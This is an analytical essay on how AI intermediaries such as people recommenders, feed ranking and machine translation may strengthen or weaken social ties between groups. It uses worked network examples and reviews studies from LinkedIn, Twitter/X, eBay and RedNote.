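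Some people who worry about AI also see ways it could connect people. Denton and colleagues say that AI may relieve social anxiety, offer new perspectives on relationships and make up for gaps in social skills. For example, someone who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot may feel more confident having it with the other person. Fisher wants people to use AI to seek new connections and to work more with other teams. Social media also provides a precedent. Aral and colleagues describe a survey of 800 undergraduates in which heavier Facebook users felt they had more bridging social capital, such as a sense of belonging to a larger community. Researchers attribute such benefits to ties being easier to keep up. However, the survey measured students' perceptions and did not count cross-group ties.

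The three barriers do not support the argument equally well. Translation helps only people who lack a common language, so it clearly favours ties between language groups. Awkwardness is probably worse across groups, but an anxious student may use new confidence to befriend classmates from the same background. Better search could favour ties within groups or between them, because the same tool can find similar people as easily as different ones.

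Rosenblat and Mobius (2004), in *Getting Closer or Drifting Apart?*, worked out how cheaper communication can separate groups. In their model, people of two types live alternately around a circle, and each can start four projects at a time. Two of these always go to the nearest people of the same type. For each of the other two, a person chooses between a next-door neighbour of the other type, who offers a benefit $U$, and someone of the same type farther away, who offers a larger benefit $V$ but costs $C$ to reach. The person chooses the distant partner if

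$$V - C > U$$

Cheaper phone calls lower $C$, so more people pass over their neighbours. The within-group share of projects rises from half, when distance is prohibitive, towards 1 as communication becomes free. But a translation tool that made the neighbour easier to work with would raise $U$, and by the same inequality more people would choose the neighbour. The effect of AI would depend on whether it mainly made distant people easier to reach or different people easier to work with.

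Rosenblat and Mobius tested the model on papers in eight leading economics journals. A potential project with a distant American coauthor was 30% more likely to go ahead in the 1990s than in the 1980s, while one with a coauthor from a dissimilar field was about 20% less likely. The second estimate was only marginally significant, and comparing two decades cannot separate the internet's effect from that of other changes. Still, easier communication seems to have made these economists choosier about their coauthors.

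Much of the public debate about AI doesn't address this question. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On human relationships, only 26% of 1,030 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions contradicted each other, compared with 82% on existential risk. One pair came from Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Huberman did not contest that but considered real human interaction preferable. Both could be right whether AI intermediaries strengthen or weaken ties between groups.

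### More cross-group ties but a smaller share

A simple test decides the third premise. Suppose within-group ties grow by a factor $g_w$ and cross-group ties by a factor $g_c$, after counting both new ties and lost ones. If the cross-group share was $s$ at the start, it becomes

$$s' = \frac{s\,g_c}{s\,g_c + (1-s)\,g_w}$$

This is smaller than $s$ whenever $g_c$ is below $g_w$, even if both are above 1. The fourth premise, applied to cross-group ties, is the separate claim that $g_c$ is below 1. The table shows possible outcomes for a network that starts with 120 within-group and 40 cross-group ties.

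| Change | $g_w$ | $g_c$ | Within-group ties | Cross-group ties | Cross-group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 120 | 40 | 25% |
| Within-group ties grow faster | 1.5 | 1.2 | 180 | 48 | 21% |
| Both grow equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 180 | 60 | 25% |
| Both shrink equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| Within-group ties shrink faster | 0.6 | 0.9 | 72 | 36 | 33% |

In the second row, people have eight more cross-group ties, yet the network is more segregated. In the last row, the network is less segregated, although people have lost ties of both kinds. Equal growth does occur in practice. Jackson, Nei and colleagues (2022) found in *The Dynamics of Networks and Homophily* that university students' connections increased over several years while homophily by gender and ethnicity stayed roughly constant.

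Whether to worry about the number or the share depends on what the ties are for. In *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, Golub and Jackson (2011) compared two ways information spreads. A person can hear of a job vacancy from a single contact, so how fast the news spreads depends on how many ties people have and not on homophily. Opinions may form more slowly, as people move towards the average view of those around them. Homophily then delays agreement, but the number of ties hardly matters above a low threshold.

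If two groups of equal size start out disagreeing and everyone repeatedly adopts the average opinion of their contacts, each round multiplies the gap between the groups by the within-group share of ties minus the cross-group share. This factor is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5, in the starting network and about 0.58 in the second row. The gap takes seven rounds to fall below 1% of its original size in the starting network and nine in the second row, despite the second row's extra cross-group ties. Those extra ties help someone looking for work, but the delay is a problem for a town council that needs both groups to agree on a budget.

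Golub and Jackson also describe a vote in which everyone wants the correct policy, but the minority group has most of the evidence for it. If people vote before talking to each other, the correct policy wins. If they talk first, they mostly share evidence within their own groups, so the majority group settles on the wrong policy and outvotes the minority. The correct policy wins again only after enough discussion between the groups, and homophily makes this take longer.

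Rosenblat and Mobius note that a larger within-group share also helps groups build institutions of their own, and give the civil rights movement as an example. They found that the average chain of coauthors between two economists became 7% or 16% shorter, depending on the period they used, even though economists had become choosier about their coauthors' fields.

AI systems can also influence opinions directly. Suppose everyone in the more segregated network gives a chatbot's opinion 20% of the weight and their contacts' opinions the rest. If the chatbot gives everyone the same view, a concern raised in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, the groups need six rounds to agree instead of nine, but the opinion they reach is partly the chatbot's. If it agrees with each user, which Denton and colleagues worry will create echo chambers, they need twelve.

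### A flawless translator

Suppose everyone has an AI translator that works instantly and without errors in any conversation. All contact between people without a common language then passes through AI, so the first premise holds easily. The third premise probably fails, at least for language groups. Two Dutch speakers gain nothing directly from the translator, so $g_w$ stays near 1 while $g_c$ rises. If people have no time for additional ties, some new cross-language ties will replace ties within their own language group, and the cross-language share will rise further.

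The result may differ for other attributes. A socialist in Antwerp might lose touch with a conservative neighbour after finding a like-minded friend in Kraków. The socialist would then have one more tie across languages and one fewer across parties. If many people did the same, language segregation would fall while political segregation rose, as Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson predicted for people who prefer others like themselves. Researchers who measured only language segregation would judge the translator a success and miss the rise in political segregation.

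Perfect translation would not remove every difficulty of dealing with foreigners either. Sethi and Yildiz (2018), in *Culture and Communication*, treat a culture as a shared way of interpreting information, so people find it easier to learn from the beliefs of their own group. But watching outsiders teaches people about their culture. The first conversations with a foreigner may therefore be the hardest, and a translator that helps people through them could have an effect that grows over time.

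The social network X provides a partial version of this experiment. In late March 2026 it introduced automatic AI translation for Japanese users, and Unseen Japan asked whether the result was more harmony or more friction. Social Media Today reported that X later extended the feature to all users, who can turn it off. Translation would count against the third premise only if it led to repeated exchanges between the same two people, since reading a stranger's translated post is not a social tie.

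### An assistant that answers every question

If an assistant correctly answered every question people once asked their acquaintances, people would have less reason to contact each other, so the first two premises seem to hold. Ties that only those questions had kept going would probably lapse.

This would increase segregation only if a larger share of cross-group ties than of within-group ties relied on questions. Suppose that half of the 40 cross-group ties did, but only 30% of the 120 within-group ties, perhaps because people also met members of their own group at lunch or at weddings. If all the ties that relied on questions lapsed, 20 cross-group and 84 within-group ties would remain, and the cross-group share would fall from 25% to 19%. If 30% of each kind relied on questions, the share would stay at 25%, although people would still lose 30% of their ties.

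People could use the time saved to form new ties, which would count against the fourth premise. The bookkeeper, for example, might have coffee with someone from another team. But needing help gives people a reason to approach someone they barely know, and in this imagined world they would need a different reason.

The assistant would also answer only the question it was asked. A colleague who explains a customs refund may mention that her department is hiring, and Fisher cites an estimate that half of jobs and internships come through personal connections. The colleague loses out too, even if she has never used the assistant, because she no longer hears news from the bookkeeper's department and has one fewer person who owes her a favour.

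## Recommender systems that choose whom people meet

On social network sites, software often introduces people to each other. Features such as Facebook's "People You May Know" and Twitter's "Who to Follow" recommend people to connect with. By some accounts, more than half of all links come from algorithmic suggestions, according to *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023). A link is not yet a tie, since two people can connect online and never exchange a word, but the recommender influences which strangers get the chance to form one.

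### From candidate to connection

A people recommender starts from pairs of users who have no link yet. A site with 100 million users has about 5 quadrillion possible pairs, so the system usually narrows them down first, such as to friends of friends, and then scores each remaining pair. Meta, X and LinkedIn all name shared connections and common interests in their public explanations (cited in Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026, *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*). LinkedIn's system has combined three predictions: whether a member will send an invitation, whether the other person will accept it, and how much the two will interact afterwards. The number of mutual connections was one of its most important inputs (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022, *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*).

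The site shows each user the candidates with the highest scores. The user ignores them or sends an invitation, which the other person accepts or declines. Each accepted invitation changes who counts as a friend of a friend, which changes the next round of scores. *Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) calls this loop the recommendation cycle. It also gives an example of how much the scoring method matters, in which five algorithms made suggestions to the same user in the same small network and picked four different people between them.

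In the earlier network of eight, Els, a Dutch speaker, has ties with the other three Dutch speakers and with one French speaker, Luc. The recommender can therefore suggest only the three French speakers she doesn't know. One of them, Marie, has ties with Els's friend Bram and, like all the French speakers, with Luc, so she and Els have two friends in common. The other two candidates also score two, so the recommender picks one of the three at random and suggests Marie. If Els and Marie become friends, the cross-group share of ties rises from 4 in 16 (25%) to 5 in 17 (29%). Els then has three friends in common with each of the remaining French speakers, because Marie knows them too, so those suggestions score higher than before.

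In this case the recommender could only have suggested a French speaker, because Els already knew everyone in her own group. *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* argues more generally that two people who share a friend but aren't friends themselves may well differ, because similar people who share a friend have often become friends already.

In a larger network, the result depends on how the recommender chooses among friends of friends. Suppose a town has 500 Dutch speakers and 500 French speakers, and each person has on average 30 ties within their language group and 10 across it, otherwise formed at random. Starting from Els, there are about 30 × 30 + 10 × 10, or 1,000, two-step paths to Dutch speakers, and 30 × 10 + 10 × 30, or 600, to French speakers. A recommender that follows one of these paths at random will suggest a French speaker about 38% of the time. That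 is more than the 25% share among existing ties but less than the 50% that completely random suggestions would give. In general, if two groups are equal in size and a share $s$ of ties cross between them, the cross-group share of two-step paths is roughly

$$2s(1-s)$$

which is larger than $s$ whenever $s$ is below one half.

But a recommender that ranks people by their number of common friends will favour Dutch speakers. Els shares on average 2 friends with a Dutch-speaking candidate and 1.2 with a French-speaking one. The difference is much greater at the top of the ranking. Among candidates who share at least five friends with her, only about 13% speak French. This recommender would therefore make the town more segregated, while the first would make it less so, although both suggest only friends of friends.

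Users can also reverse the effect through which suggestions they accept. If people accepted suggestions from the other language group half as often as suggestions from their own, the first recommender's cross-group share would fall from 38% to just below the town's original 25%.

### Weak ties on LinkedIn

The largest experiments on a people recommender took place on LinkedIn between 2015 and 2019. LinkedIn randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of its algorithm, and those members formed about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs. Rajkumar and colleagues later analysed the records. The first wave, in 2015, covered over 4 million members and 19 million new connections. The second, in 2019, covered more than 16 million members and compared seven versions of the algorithm.

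The researchers measured the strength of a connection by the share of contacts the two members had in common and by how often they exchanged messages. They calculated the share with the same overlap formula that Onnela and colleagues had applied to phone calls, and counted a new connection as weak if its overlap was below the median.

In 2019, two of the versions led members to add more weak ties and two led them to add fewer. Some versions also raised or lowered the total number of new connections, while others left it about the same. This variation let the researchers separate the effect of having weaker ties from the effect of having more ties.

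Random assignment was necessary because people who are looking for work also tend to network more. Rajkumar and colleagues therefore used only the differences in members' connections caused by the assigned algorithm, a method called instrumental variables. They counted a job move as made through a tie when a member joined a company where a connection had started at least a year earlier and the two had been connected for at least a year. A move could meet this definition even if the connection never mentioned the vacancy or recommended the member.

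In the raw data, stronger ties were associated with more job moves, but in the experiments this relationship reversed. The chance that a new connection led to a job rose with the number of mutual friends up to about ten, then fell. When tie strength was measured by message frequency, the weakest ties helped most and the strongest helped least. Moderately weak ties may help because they spread news well. In the phone-call simulations, most people first heard a piece of news through a tie of intermediate strength.

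The pattern also varied by industry, although the researchers could measure this only through job applications in the following three months. Weak ties produced more applications than strong ones in industries that used more software or were better suited to remote work, while strong ties produced more in industries that used less software.

The experiments are strong evidence that a recommender can change the structure of people's networks, and with it their careers, but they don't show whether the new connections crossed lines of class, language or ethnicity. In this study, a "weak" tie is one between people who have few mutual contacts or exchange few messages, and such people may belong to the same social group. The study's measure of "network diversity" records only how far a member's contacts are unconnected to each other.

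An older and much smaller trial measured something closer to this. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2010 comparison of several recommenders on IBM's internal network, SocialBlue, which found that the recommenders reduced homophily between groups. Users accepted friend-of-friend suggestions most often, but the resulting links had the least activity. If that holds elsewhere, the suggestions people accept most often may be the least likely to become active ties.

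Trials like these also face the spillover problem, since a suggestion to one member creates a link for two. Rajkumar and colleagues checked that the versions did not change how many invitations other members received. Segregation is harder to measure with such trials. When Zhang and colleagues simulated trials in a growing network, the estimates were too high for a recommender that matched similar people and too low for one that suggested friends of friends, even after they corrected for spillover.

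### An audit of Twitter's suggestions

Outside researchers can study a platform's algorithm by creating accounts that follow its recommendations, since they usually cannot randomize the algorithm itself. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) used 20 automated accounts to audit Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature during the 2022 US midterm elections. Each account began by following one Democratic or Republican candidate for the Senate. Half then followed accounts that Twitter recommended, while the other half followed accounts that their existing contacts had retweeted, which the researchers called social endorsement. For comparison, the researchers collected the follow lists of 928 real users who followed the same candidates.

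| First account followed | How the network grew | Density | Reciprocity | Separate parts | Share leaning to the candidate's side | E-I index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Recommendations | 0.18 | 0.77 | 14.0 | 41% | 0.31 |
| Democrat | Endorsements | 0.07 | 0.61 | 25.8 | 51% | −0.02 |
| Democrat | Real users | – | – | – | 47% | 0.07 |
| Republican | Recommendations | 0.19 | 0.72 | 17.8 | 20% | 0.61 |
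| Republican | Endorsements | 0.13 | 0.61 | 31.2 | 79% | −0.58 |
| Republican | Real users | – | – | – | 43% | 0.15 |

Density is the share of possible follow links that exist among the accounts in a network, and reciprocity is the share of links that run both ways. The third measure is the number of separate parts left after removing the automated account. On all three measures, recommendations led to more closely knit networks than endorsements did, but these networks were also less uniform politically. The difference was greatest for accounts that started with a Republican. Of the accounts they followed on Twitter's recommendation, 20% leaned right, compared with 79% of those they followed through endorsements. Real users fell in between. A researcher who inferred political uniformity from density alone would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion.

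The E-I index, however, may overstate how bipartisan the recommended networks were. Duskin and colleagues labelled an account as left- or right-leaning only if at least 80% of its election-related retweets favoured one side, and called the rest neutral. Five of the six index values in the table match a calculation that counts every neutral account as a cross-party contact. For instance, if 20% of contacts share the candidate's leaning and the other 80% count as external, the index is about 0.6. An account that followed mostly apolitical users would therefore get a high score without hearing from the other party.

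The recommended accounts were also popular. For accounts that started with a Democrat, the typical recommended account had about 396,000 followers, compared with 22,000 for the typical endorsed one. Four of the five algorithms that Ferrara and colleagues tested in simulations similarly favoured accounts that already had many followers. Following someone with 396,000 followers will seldom lead to repeated contact, so the audit measured whom people could hear from more than whom they might get to know.

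The audit used only 20 automated accounts, and Twitter suspended one of them. The accounts accepted whatever the recommender offered and never posted or replied, whereas a real user would probably have been more selective. The audit also predates the upheaval at Twitter, now X, so its results describe an earlier version of the recommender.

### Why the models disagree

Much of the research on people recommenders uses simulations, because platforms rarely allow experiments on whole networks. The simulation results appear to conflict. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, found that linking people who have many friends in common can polarize opinions, even if nobody tries to avoid disagreement. *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* found that linking friends of friends makes segregated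 networks more integrated.

Part of the explanation is how friends of friends are chosen. Santos and colleagues favoured pairs with many friends in common, which produced close-knit communities. According to the University of Amsterdam's summary of the research, people in such communities are less likely to meet other viewpoints, so different opinions can persist side by side. *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* instead assumed that all pairs with a common friend were equally likely to form a tie. The two recommenders in Els's town differ in the same way. The one that gave every friend of a friend an equal chance suggested a French speaker 38% of the time, while the one that favoured people with many common friends did so only 13% of the time at the top of its ranking.

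The same paper shows that the answer also depends on what closure is compared with. It proves that, in a large random network with homophily, closing a randomly chosen two-step path raises the cross-group share of ties. But with groups of equal size, adding a tie between two random strangers would raise it more. In Els's town, 38% of the ties added by closure would cross groups, compared with 25% of existing ties and 50% of ties between random strangers. Random strangers are an unrealistic alternative because few people would accept such suggestions. Compared with ties that people form mostly within their own group, closure could raise the cross-group share more, provided that the network was not too segregated to begin with.

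The result is more favourable still in a model of newcomers, such as students arriving at a university. Each newcomer first makes $N_S$ friends from their own group and $N_D$ from the other, then meets $N_F$ more people through them. A share $\alpha$ of these later friends comes through the friends from the newcomer's own group. With two groups, the cross-group share of ties eventually settles at

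$$\frac{N_D + (1-\alpha)N_F}{N_S + N_D + 2(1-\alpha)N_F}$$

If newcomers make six friends from their own group and two from the other, and never meet anyone through them, 25% of their friends are from the other group. If they also meet eight friends of friends, three-quarters of them through friends from their own group, that share rises to 33%. It also rises if their total number of friends stays the same but they make fewer at the start, in the same proportions, and more through introductions.

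*Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* reached the opposite conclusion because it made a different assumption about acceptance. In its model, people prefer their own group even when a mutual friend introduces them. *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* reran a version of the model without this preference at introductions, and closure then reduced segregation. Closure could not reduce segregation if the two groups started with no ties between them and people met only through friends. A friend-of-friend recommender can therefore add ties between groups only if at least one already exists.

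*The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2022) found that a recommender's effect depends on the starting network. The researchers simulated networks of 400 people with about 5,500 links, with and without a recommender, and measured how closely each person's opinion matched the average opinion of the people they followed. Every recommender they tested increased this match when people mostly agreed with their own community but still had many links to other communities. When the network was already divided, the recommenders had little effect, and some reduced the match by suggesting people from farther away. Recommenders may therefore do the most harm where communities still have many links to each other.

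Which links people dropped had a much larger effect. In these simulations, anyone who accepted a suggestion also dropped an old link. When people dropped links at random, one widely used recommender raised the correlation between people's opinions and those of their contacts by 0.02 or 0.08, depending on how opinions spread. When they were more likely to drop links to people they disagreed with, the correlation rose by 0.42 or 0.76. These figures are for networks with many links between communities and strong initial agreement within them. A platform that counted only the links its recommender had added would miss most of this change.

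*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) simulates people who either adopt a contact's opinion or replace a link with one to someone who agrees with them. The network tended to split into two large parts when people could choose anyone like-minded, but it broke into many small groups and isolated individuals when they could choose only like-minded friends of friends. Most simulations involved only 100 people, although networks of 200 and 400 behaved similarly.

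Dantas Franco and colleagues let the recommender combine the two kinds of similarity. In their model, the probability of suggesting person $j$ to person $i$ is

$$\rho H_{ij} + (1-\rho)S_{ij}$$

where $H_{ij}$ depends on how similar their opinions are, $S_{ij}$ on how many friends they have in common, and $\rho$ is the weight on opinions. When the algorithm responded strongly to both, a high weight on opinions produced two separate camps of similar size. A low weight produced one large group and many small ones. But when the algorithm matched opinions strongly and responded only weakly to common friends, the network could stay connected and opinions became more moderate. Dantas Franco and colleagues conclude that some reliance on common friends can offset the divisive effect of matching by opinion. In the model of Veider and colleagues, common friends made matters worse, because there people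 could use them only to find others who already agreed with them.

Disconnection in all these models depends on people losing old links when they gain new ones, because adding a link can never split a network. The researchers justify this assumption by saying that attention is limited. That is reasonable for actual contact, but not for the lists that platforms keep, where an old friend can remain for years after contact ends. To test the models properly, researchers would need to know whom users stop talking to after accepting a suggestion, but LinkedIn's published results are about the links that people gained.

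The recommender's influence can also outlast its use. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, matching similar people raised homophily, while picking friends of friends at random lowered it. Both effects faded after the recommender was switched off, but more slowly than they would have otherwise, because newcomers kept meeting people through links it had created earlier.

### Feeds that change whom people hear from

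Feed ranking selects posts instead of people. The system gathers posts a user might see, scores each by predicting how the user will respond, and puts the highest-scoring ones first. According to the University of St. Gallen, X's "For You" feed reorders posts and adds some from accounts the user doesn't follow, while its "Following" feed shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Neither feed adds or removes a tie by itself. But people often keep up with acquaintances by reacting to their news, and they can't congratulate a former classmate on a new job if they never see the announcement.

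Friends' posts now take up little of the time people spend on Facebook and Instagram, according to the US court figures. Much of the other content comes from accounts users don't follow. Users are probably most at risk of losing touch with people whose photos they used to comment on but whom they would never message privately.

Until recently, the main experiments on feeds came from Meta's platforms during the 2020 US election. Switching users from the ranked feed to a chronological one did not detectably change their political attitudes. Showing people less reshared content did not reduce polarization either, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025). These results are relevant to fears about echo chambers, but the participants had already used ranked feeds for years. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that the experiments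 could not determine whether early exposure had already shaped their views.

Newer experiments have found effects, partly because researchers can now change a feed without the platform's help. One team used a browser extension to raise or lower the rank of posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that people disliked the other party more when they saw more of these posts and less when they saw fewer. In that paper's own controlled experiment, rankings that combined personalization with a reward for engagement led people to consume more ideologically extreme content and divided audiences further.

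*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on 9,386 social media users, most of whom joined in August and September 2024. Four of the algorithms were meant to reduce polarization, and the fifth was meant to increase knowledge of the news. The experiment found statistically significant effects on polarization, positive experiences of the platform and active time. It shows that ranking can influence how people feel about their political opponents. People who dislike the other party less may also be more willing to accept friend requests from its supporters, but this is conjecture.

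*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring connections. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned about 5,000 active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used the platform more, moved towards more conservative policy positions and began to follow more conservative political activists. Switching to the chronological feed had little effect on people's views or on whom they followed, according to Nature Asia. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

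The follow lists help explain why the two switches had different effects. The algorithm showed people posts from activists, and some people followed those activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Their chronological feeds then continued to show the activists' posts. Following an activist rarely creates a social tie, because the activist seldom follows back or replies. But the experiment shows that a feed can change which accounts later feeds draw from, much as adding a recommended friend changes who becomes a friend of a friend.

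Researchers can learn only a limited amount by switching ranking off for a few weeks, because the chronological feed they use for comparison comes from accounts that users may have found through ranking. *Opinion dynamics* also points out that changing a feed alters how people interact. A trial that changed the feed for entire groups of friends and counted their replies and private messages to one another could show whether ranking makes acquaintances lose touch.

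## Translation tools and ties between language communities

A people recommender can suggest a French speaker to Els, but the two still need a way to talk. Most links on social media join people who share a nationality or a language, as Mendelsohn, Ghosh and colleagues note in *Bridging Nations* (2023), and many of the others depend on people who know two languages. Translation software now does some of what these bilingual people do. It could create ties between language communities by letting people talk without a common language, but it could also end some ties because people no longer need a bilingual neighbour or colleague.

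### People who post in two languages

Mendelsohn and colleagues measured how much multilingual users contribute to the flow of information between languages on European Twitter. In a sample of posts from 2012 to 2020, they counted two users as linked if each had mentioned the other at least once, so a link was not necessarily a social tie. They examined one pair of countries at a time, such as Germany and Turkey, and called a user multilingual if at least 10% of their original posts were in each country's main language. Of the 8.0 million users they could classify, 13.6% posted in both their own country's main language and another European one. The share ranged from 3.3% in the United Kingdom to 46.9% in Norway.

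The first outcome was betweenness centrality, the proportion of shortest paths between other people in a network that run through a given person. Someone with a high score is well placed to pass on news that others would not otherwise hear. Posting in both languages raised a person's score by an estimated 13.5%.

The second outcome was whether users who posted in only one language shared web domains typical of the other language. Having a link with a multilingual user multiplied the odds by 15.57, a ratio that is so large partly because such sharing was rare to begin with. The researchers also report a 20% increase in the probability of sharing, which is consistent with that ratio only if it means percentage points. A rise from just under 2% to about 22% would fit both figures. The odds of sharing the other language's hashtags roughly quadrupled.

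Multilingual contacts mattered more when the two countries were far apart, and more for politics, health campaigns and job openings than for entertainment. News of a Korean pop group reaches fans abroad by many routes, but people in Madrid may hear about a job in Riga only if someone among them reads Latvian. The effects varied a good deal between countries. When the researchers estimated them separately for each country in each pair, about half were clearly positive, fewer than 4% were clearly negative, and the rest could have been zero.

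The researchers could not randomly assign people to be multilingual, so they used matching. They estimated each user's probability of being multilingual, or of having a multilingual contact, from features such as number of links, followers, account age and posting rate. They then sorted users into 25 groups with similar probabilities and compared users within each group. This makes it unlikely that multilingual users score higher only because they are more active or more popular.

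However, matching cannot account for differences that a Twitter profile doesn't record. A German whose parents came from Turkey may post in Turkish and also have cousins in Izmir, who would connect her to Turkey even if she posted only in German. A German football fan may befriend a Turkish speaker because he already follows a Turkish club, and he would have shared Turkish links without that friendship. In both cases, the method would attribute to language an effect of family or interests. The method could also underestimate the effect of language, because it compares people with similar numbers of links. If knowing a second language brings someone more links, the estimate leaves out that part of the benefit.

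Mendelsohn and colleagues also describe earlier research that deleted every multilingual user from a Twitter network. The largest connected part shrank, and more small fragments broke off than when the researcher deleted the same number of randomly chosen monolingual users. This is evidence about what happens when multilingual users are removed, whereas translation software leaves them in the network and changes why people contact them.

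### When the go-between is no longer needed

Suppose that, of the eight people in the earlier network, only Els speaks both languages. Everyone still has ties with everyone else in their own language group, but the only cross-language ties are Els's with Luc and Marie. The other seven people form 21 pairs. In 12 of these pairs, one person speaks Dutch and the other French, and the two can reach each other only through Els. Her betweenness centrality is therefore 12/21, or 57%.

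A translation tool could let the other three Dutch speakers each form a tie with a French speaker, say one with Luc and two with the French speakers Els doesn't know. But Luc and Marie may have stayed in touch with Els partly because she explained their letters from the city council. If a phone can explain the letters, those two ties may lapse.

| Change | Cross-language ties | Cross-language share | Els's betweenness | Average steps from a Dutch to a French speaker | Separate parts |
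|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before translation | 2 | 14% | 57% | 2.25 | 1 |
| Three new ties, Els keeps hers | 5 | 29% | 10% | 1.69 | 1 |
| Three new ties, Els loses hers | 3 | 20% | 0% | 1.88 | 1 |
| One new tie, Els loses hers | 1 | 8% | 0% | 2.5 | 1 |
| No new ties, Els loses hers | 0 | 0% | 0% | No path | 2 |

Els's betweenness falls in every case, even when the two groups end up closer together. If Mendelsohn and colleagues repeated their study today and found that multilingual users had become less central, they could not conclude from that alone that language communities had drifted apart. They would also have to count the links between people with no common language.

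The last row is the most worrying case, and it can occur even when the translation is good. People often use translation tools without talking to anyone, for example to read a letter, a menu or a stranger's post. Luc could understand everything the council sends him without ever speaking to a Dutch speaker again.

Translation tools could also reduce the number of people like Els. Mendelsohn and colleagues cite research which found that bloggers who bridged language communities were often migrants or language learners. Someone who can translate any message has less need to take evening language classes. But someone who makes a friend in Kraków through a translation app may start learning Polish because of that friendship.

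Either effect would take a long time to show up in a network. Suppose 20% of adults are bilingual, people learn a second language before they turn 20 or not at all, and adult life lasts 50 years. If the share of young people who learn one halved today, 18% of adults would still be bilingual in ten years, and it would take 50 years to reach 10%. The change would appear much sooner in course enrolments and in job advertisements that ask for languages than in a count of ties.

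### Reading, buying and keeping in touch

The evidence on translation tools is generally weaker for outcomes that require more commitment, although the best study is about sales. Reading a translated post involves only one person, a sale involves two people who may deal with each other only once, and a tie requires two people to keep interacting.

In 2014, eBay replaced Bing Translator with its own machine translation system for item titles, starting with English and Spanish. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu found in *Does machine translation affect international trade?* that the new system increased exports on the platform by 10.9%. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at 17.5%. Either figure is large for a modest improvement in translation quality. Dizikes reported in *When machine learning packs an economic punch* that the share of Spanish titles expert reviewers found acceptable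 rose from 82% to 90%.

This was a natural experiment, in which the researchers studied a change they had not arranged. eBay did not pick countries at random, so something else that happened in 2014 could have contributed. But trade rose by an additional 1.06% for each extra word in an item's title, which is what one would expect if translation was the cause, since longer titles contain more to translate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the effect to lower search costs, because shoppers could tell more easily what was for sale. A buyer in Mexico could order a jacket without ever writing to the seller in Ohio. The study is strong evidence that better translation increases trade across languages, but it didn't measure whether buyers and sellers got to know each other.

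Reading across languages has grown mainly because platforms now translate posts without being asked. Most users ignore buttons that offer a translation, according to *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026). X released automatic translation, which uses its AI system Grok, to users worldwide in early April 2026 (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Meta is testing automatic translation from Chinese, Japanese and Korean into English for US users of Threads (Hutchinson, 2026, *Threads tests automatic post translations*).

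Some of the resulting encounters were friendly. Unseen Japan reports that a Japanese manga artist's story about meeting American soldiers in a barbecue restaurant got about 24 million views, and that former US service members replied with their own memories. Sarah Rogers, a US undersecretary of state, welcomed the exchanges and said she had gained many new Japanese followers (Jiji Press, *U.S. Welcomes Growing Exchanges with Japan via X*). However, following an official or replying once to an artist does not amount to a social tie.

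Others were hostile. In October 2026, during mass protests in France, Japanese users shared false images of the unrest as a warning about immigration, and French-speaking users answered with insults about Japan's wartime history. One joke about the bombing of Hiroshima got more than 324,000 likes, according to *Why French and Japanese X Users Declared War On Each Other* (Allen, 2026). Allen writes that automatic translation brought the quarrel to people who might never have seen it otherwise.

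*Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) reviews psychological research showing that negative contact between groups predicts prejudice more strongly than positive contact predicts its reduction. It also reports that most of the contact researchers have measured between online communities was not hostile. A quarrel that makes the news is therefore a poor guide to the average translated exchange. The main risk to ties is probably that people who have seen the insults in such quarrels become less willing to answer a polite message from the other country.

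Elon Musk, the owner of X, announced that Grok would recommend posts in other languages as well as translate them. *La traduction par IA, nouvel eldorado des radicalités en ligne* (Mendès France, 2026) argues that this has given far-right influencers a worldwide audience. A bilingual friend also chooses what to pass on, but she might share a job advertisement because she knows who is looking for work. In the study of European Twitter, bilingual users made the most difference for jobs, health campaigns and politics. The translated posts that became famous on X in 2026 were about barbecue, soldiers and old wars. However, viral posts are the ones journalists hear about, and Grok may also be delivering plenty of useful news to small audiences.

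The closest evidence on lasting contact comes from the Chinese app Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English). In January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok, more than three million English-speaking users moved there, and the company added translation based on a large language model within days. Feng, Dong and Lei tracked 1,299 of the American newcomers until June in *Refugees of the Digital Space* (2025). The newcomers' posts peaked at 2,106 on 19 January and fell to 64 on 4 April, and most of the users went inactive.

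This doesn't show that translation failed. TikTok was down for only about 12 hours, so most newcomers soon had no reason to stay. Some may also have made Chinese friends and moved the conversation to another app. Feng and colleagues did not collect replies to comments, so their data cannot show whether any American and Chinese users kept writing to each other. They conclude that the newcomers still preferred their own culture, but publish no figures for the index behind this claim.

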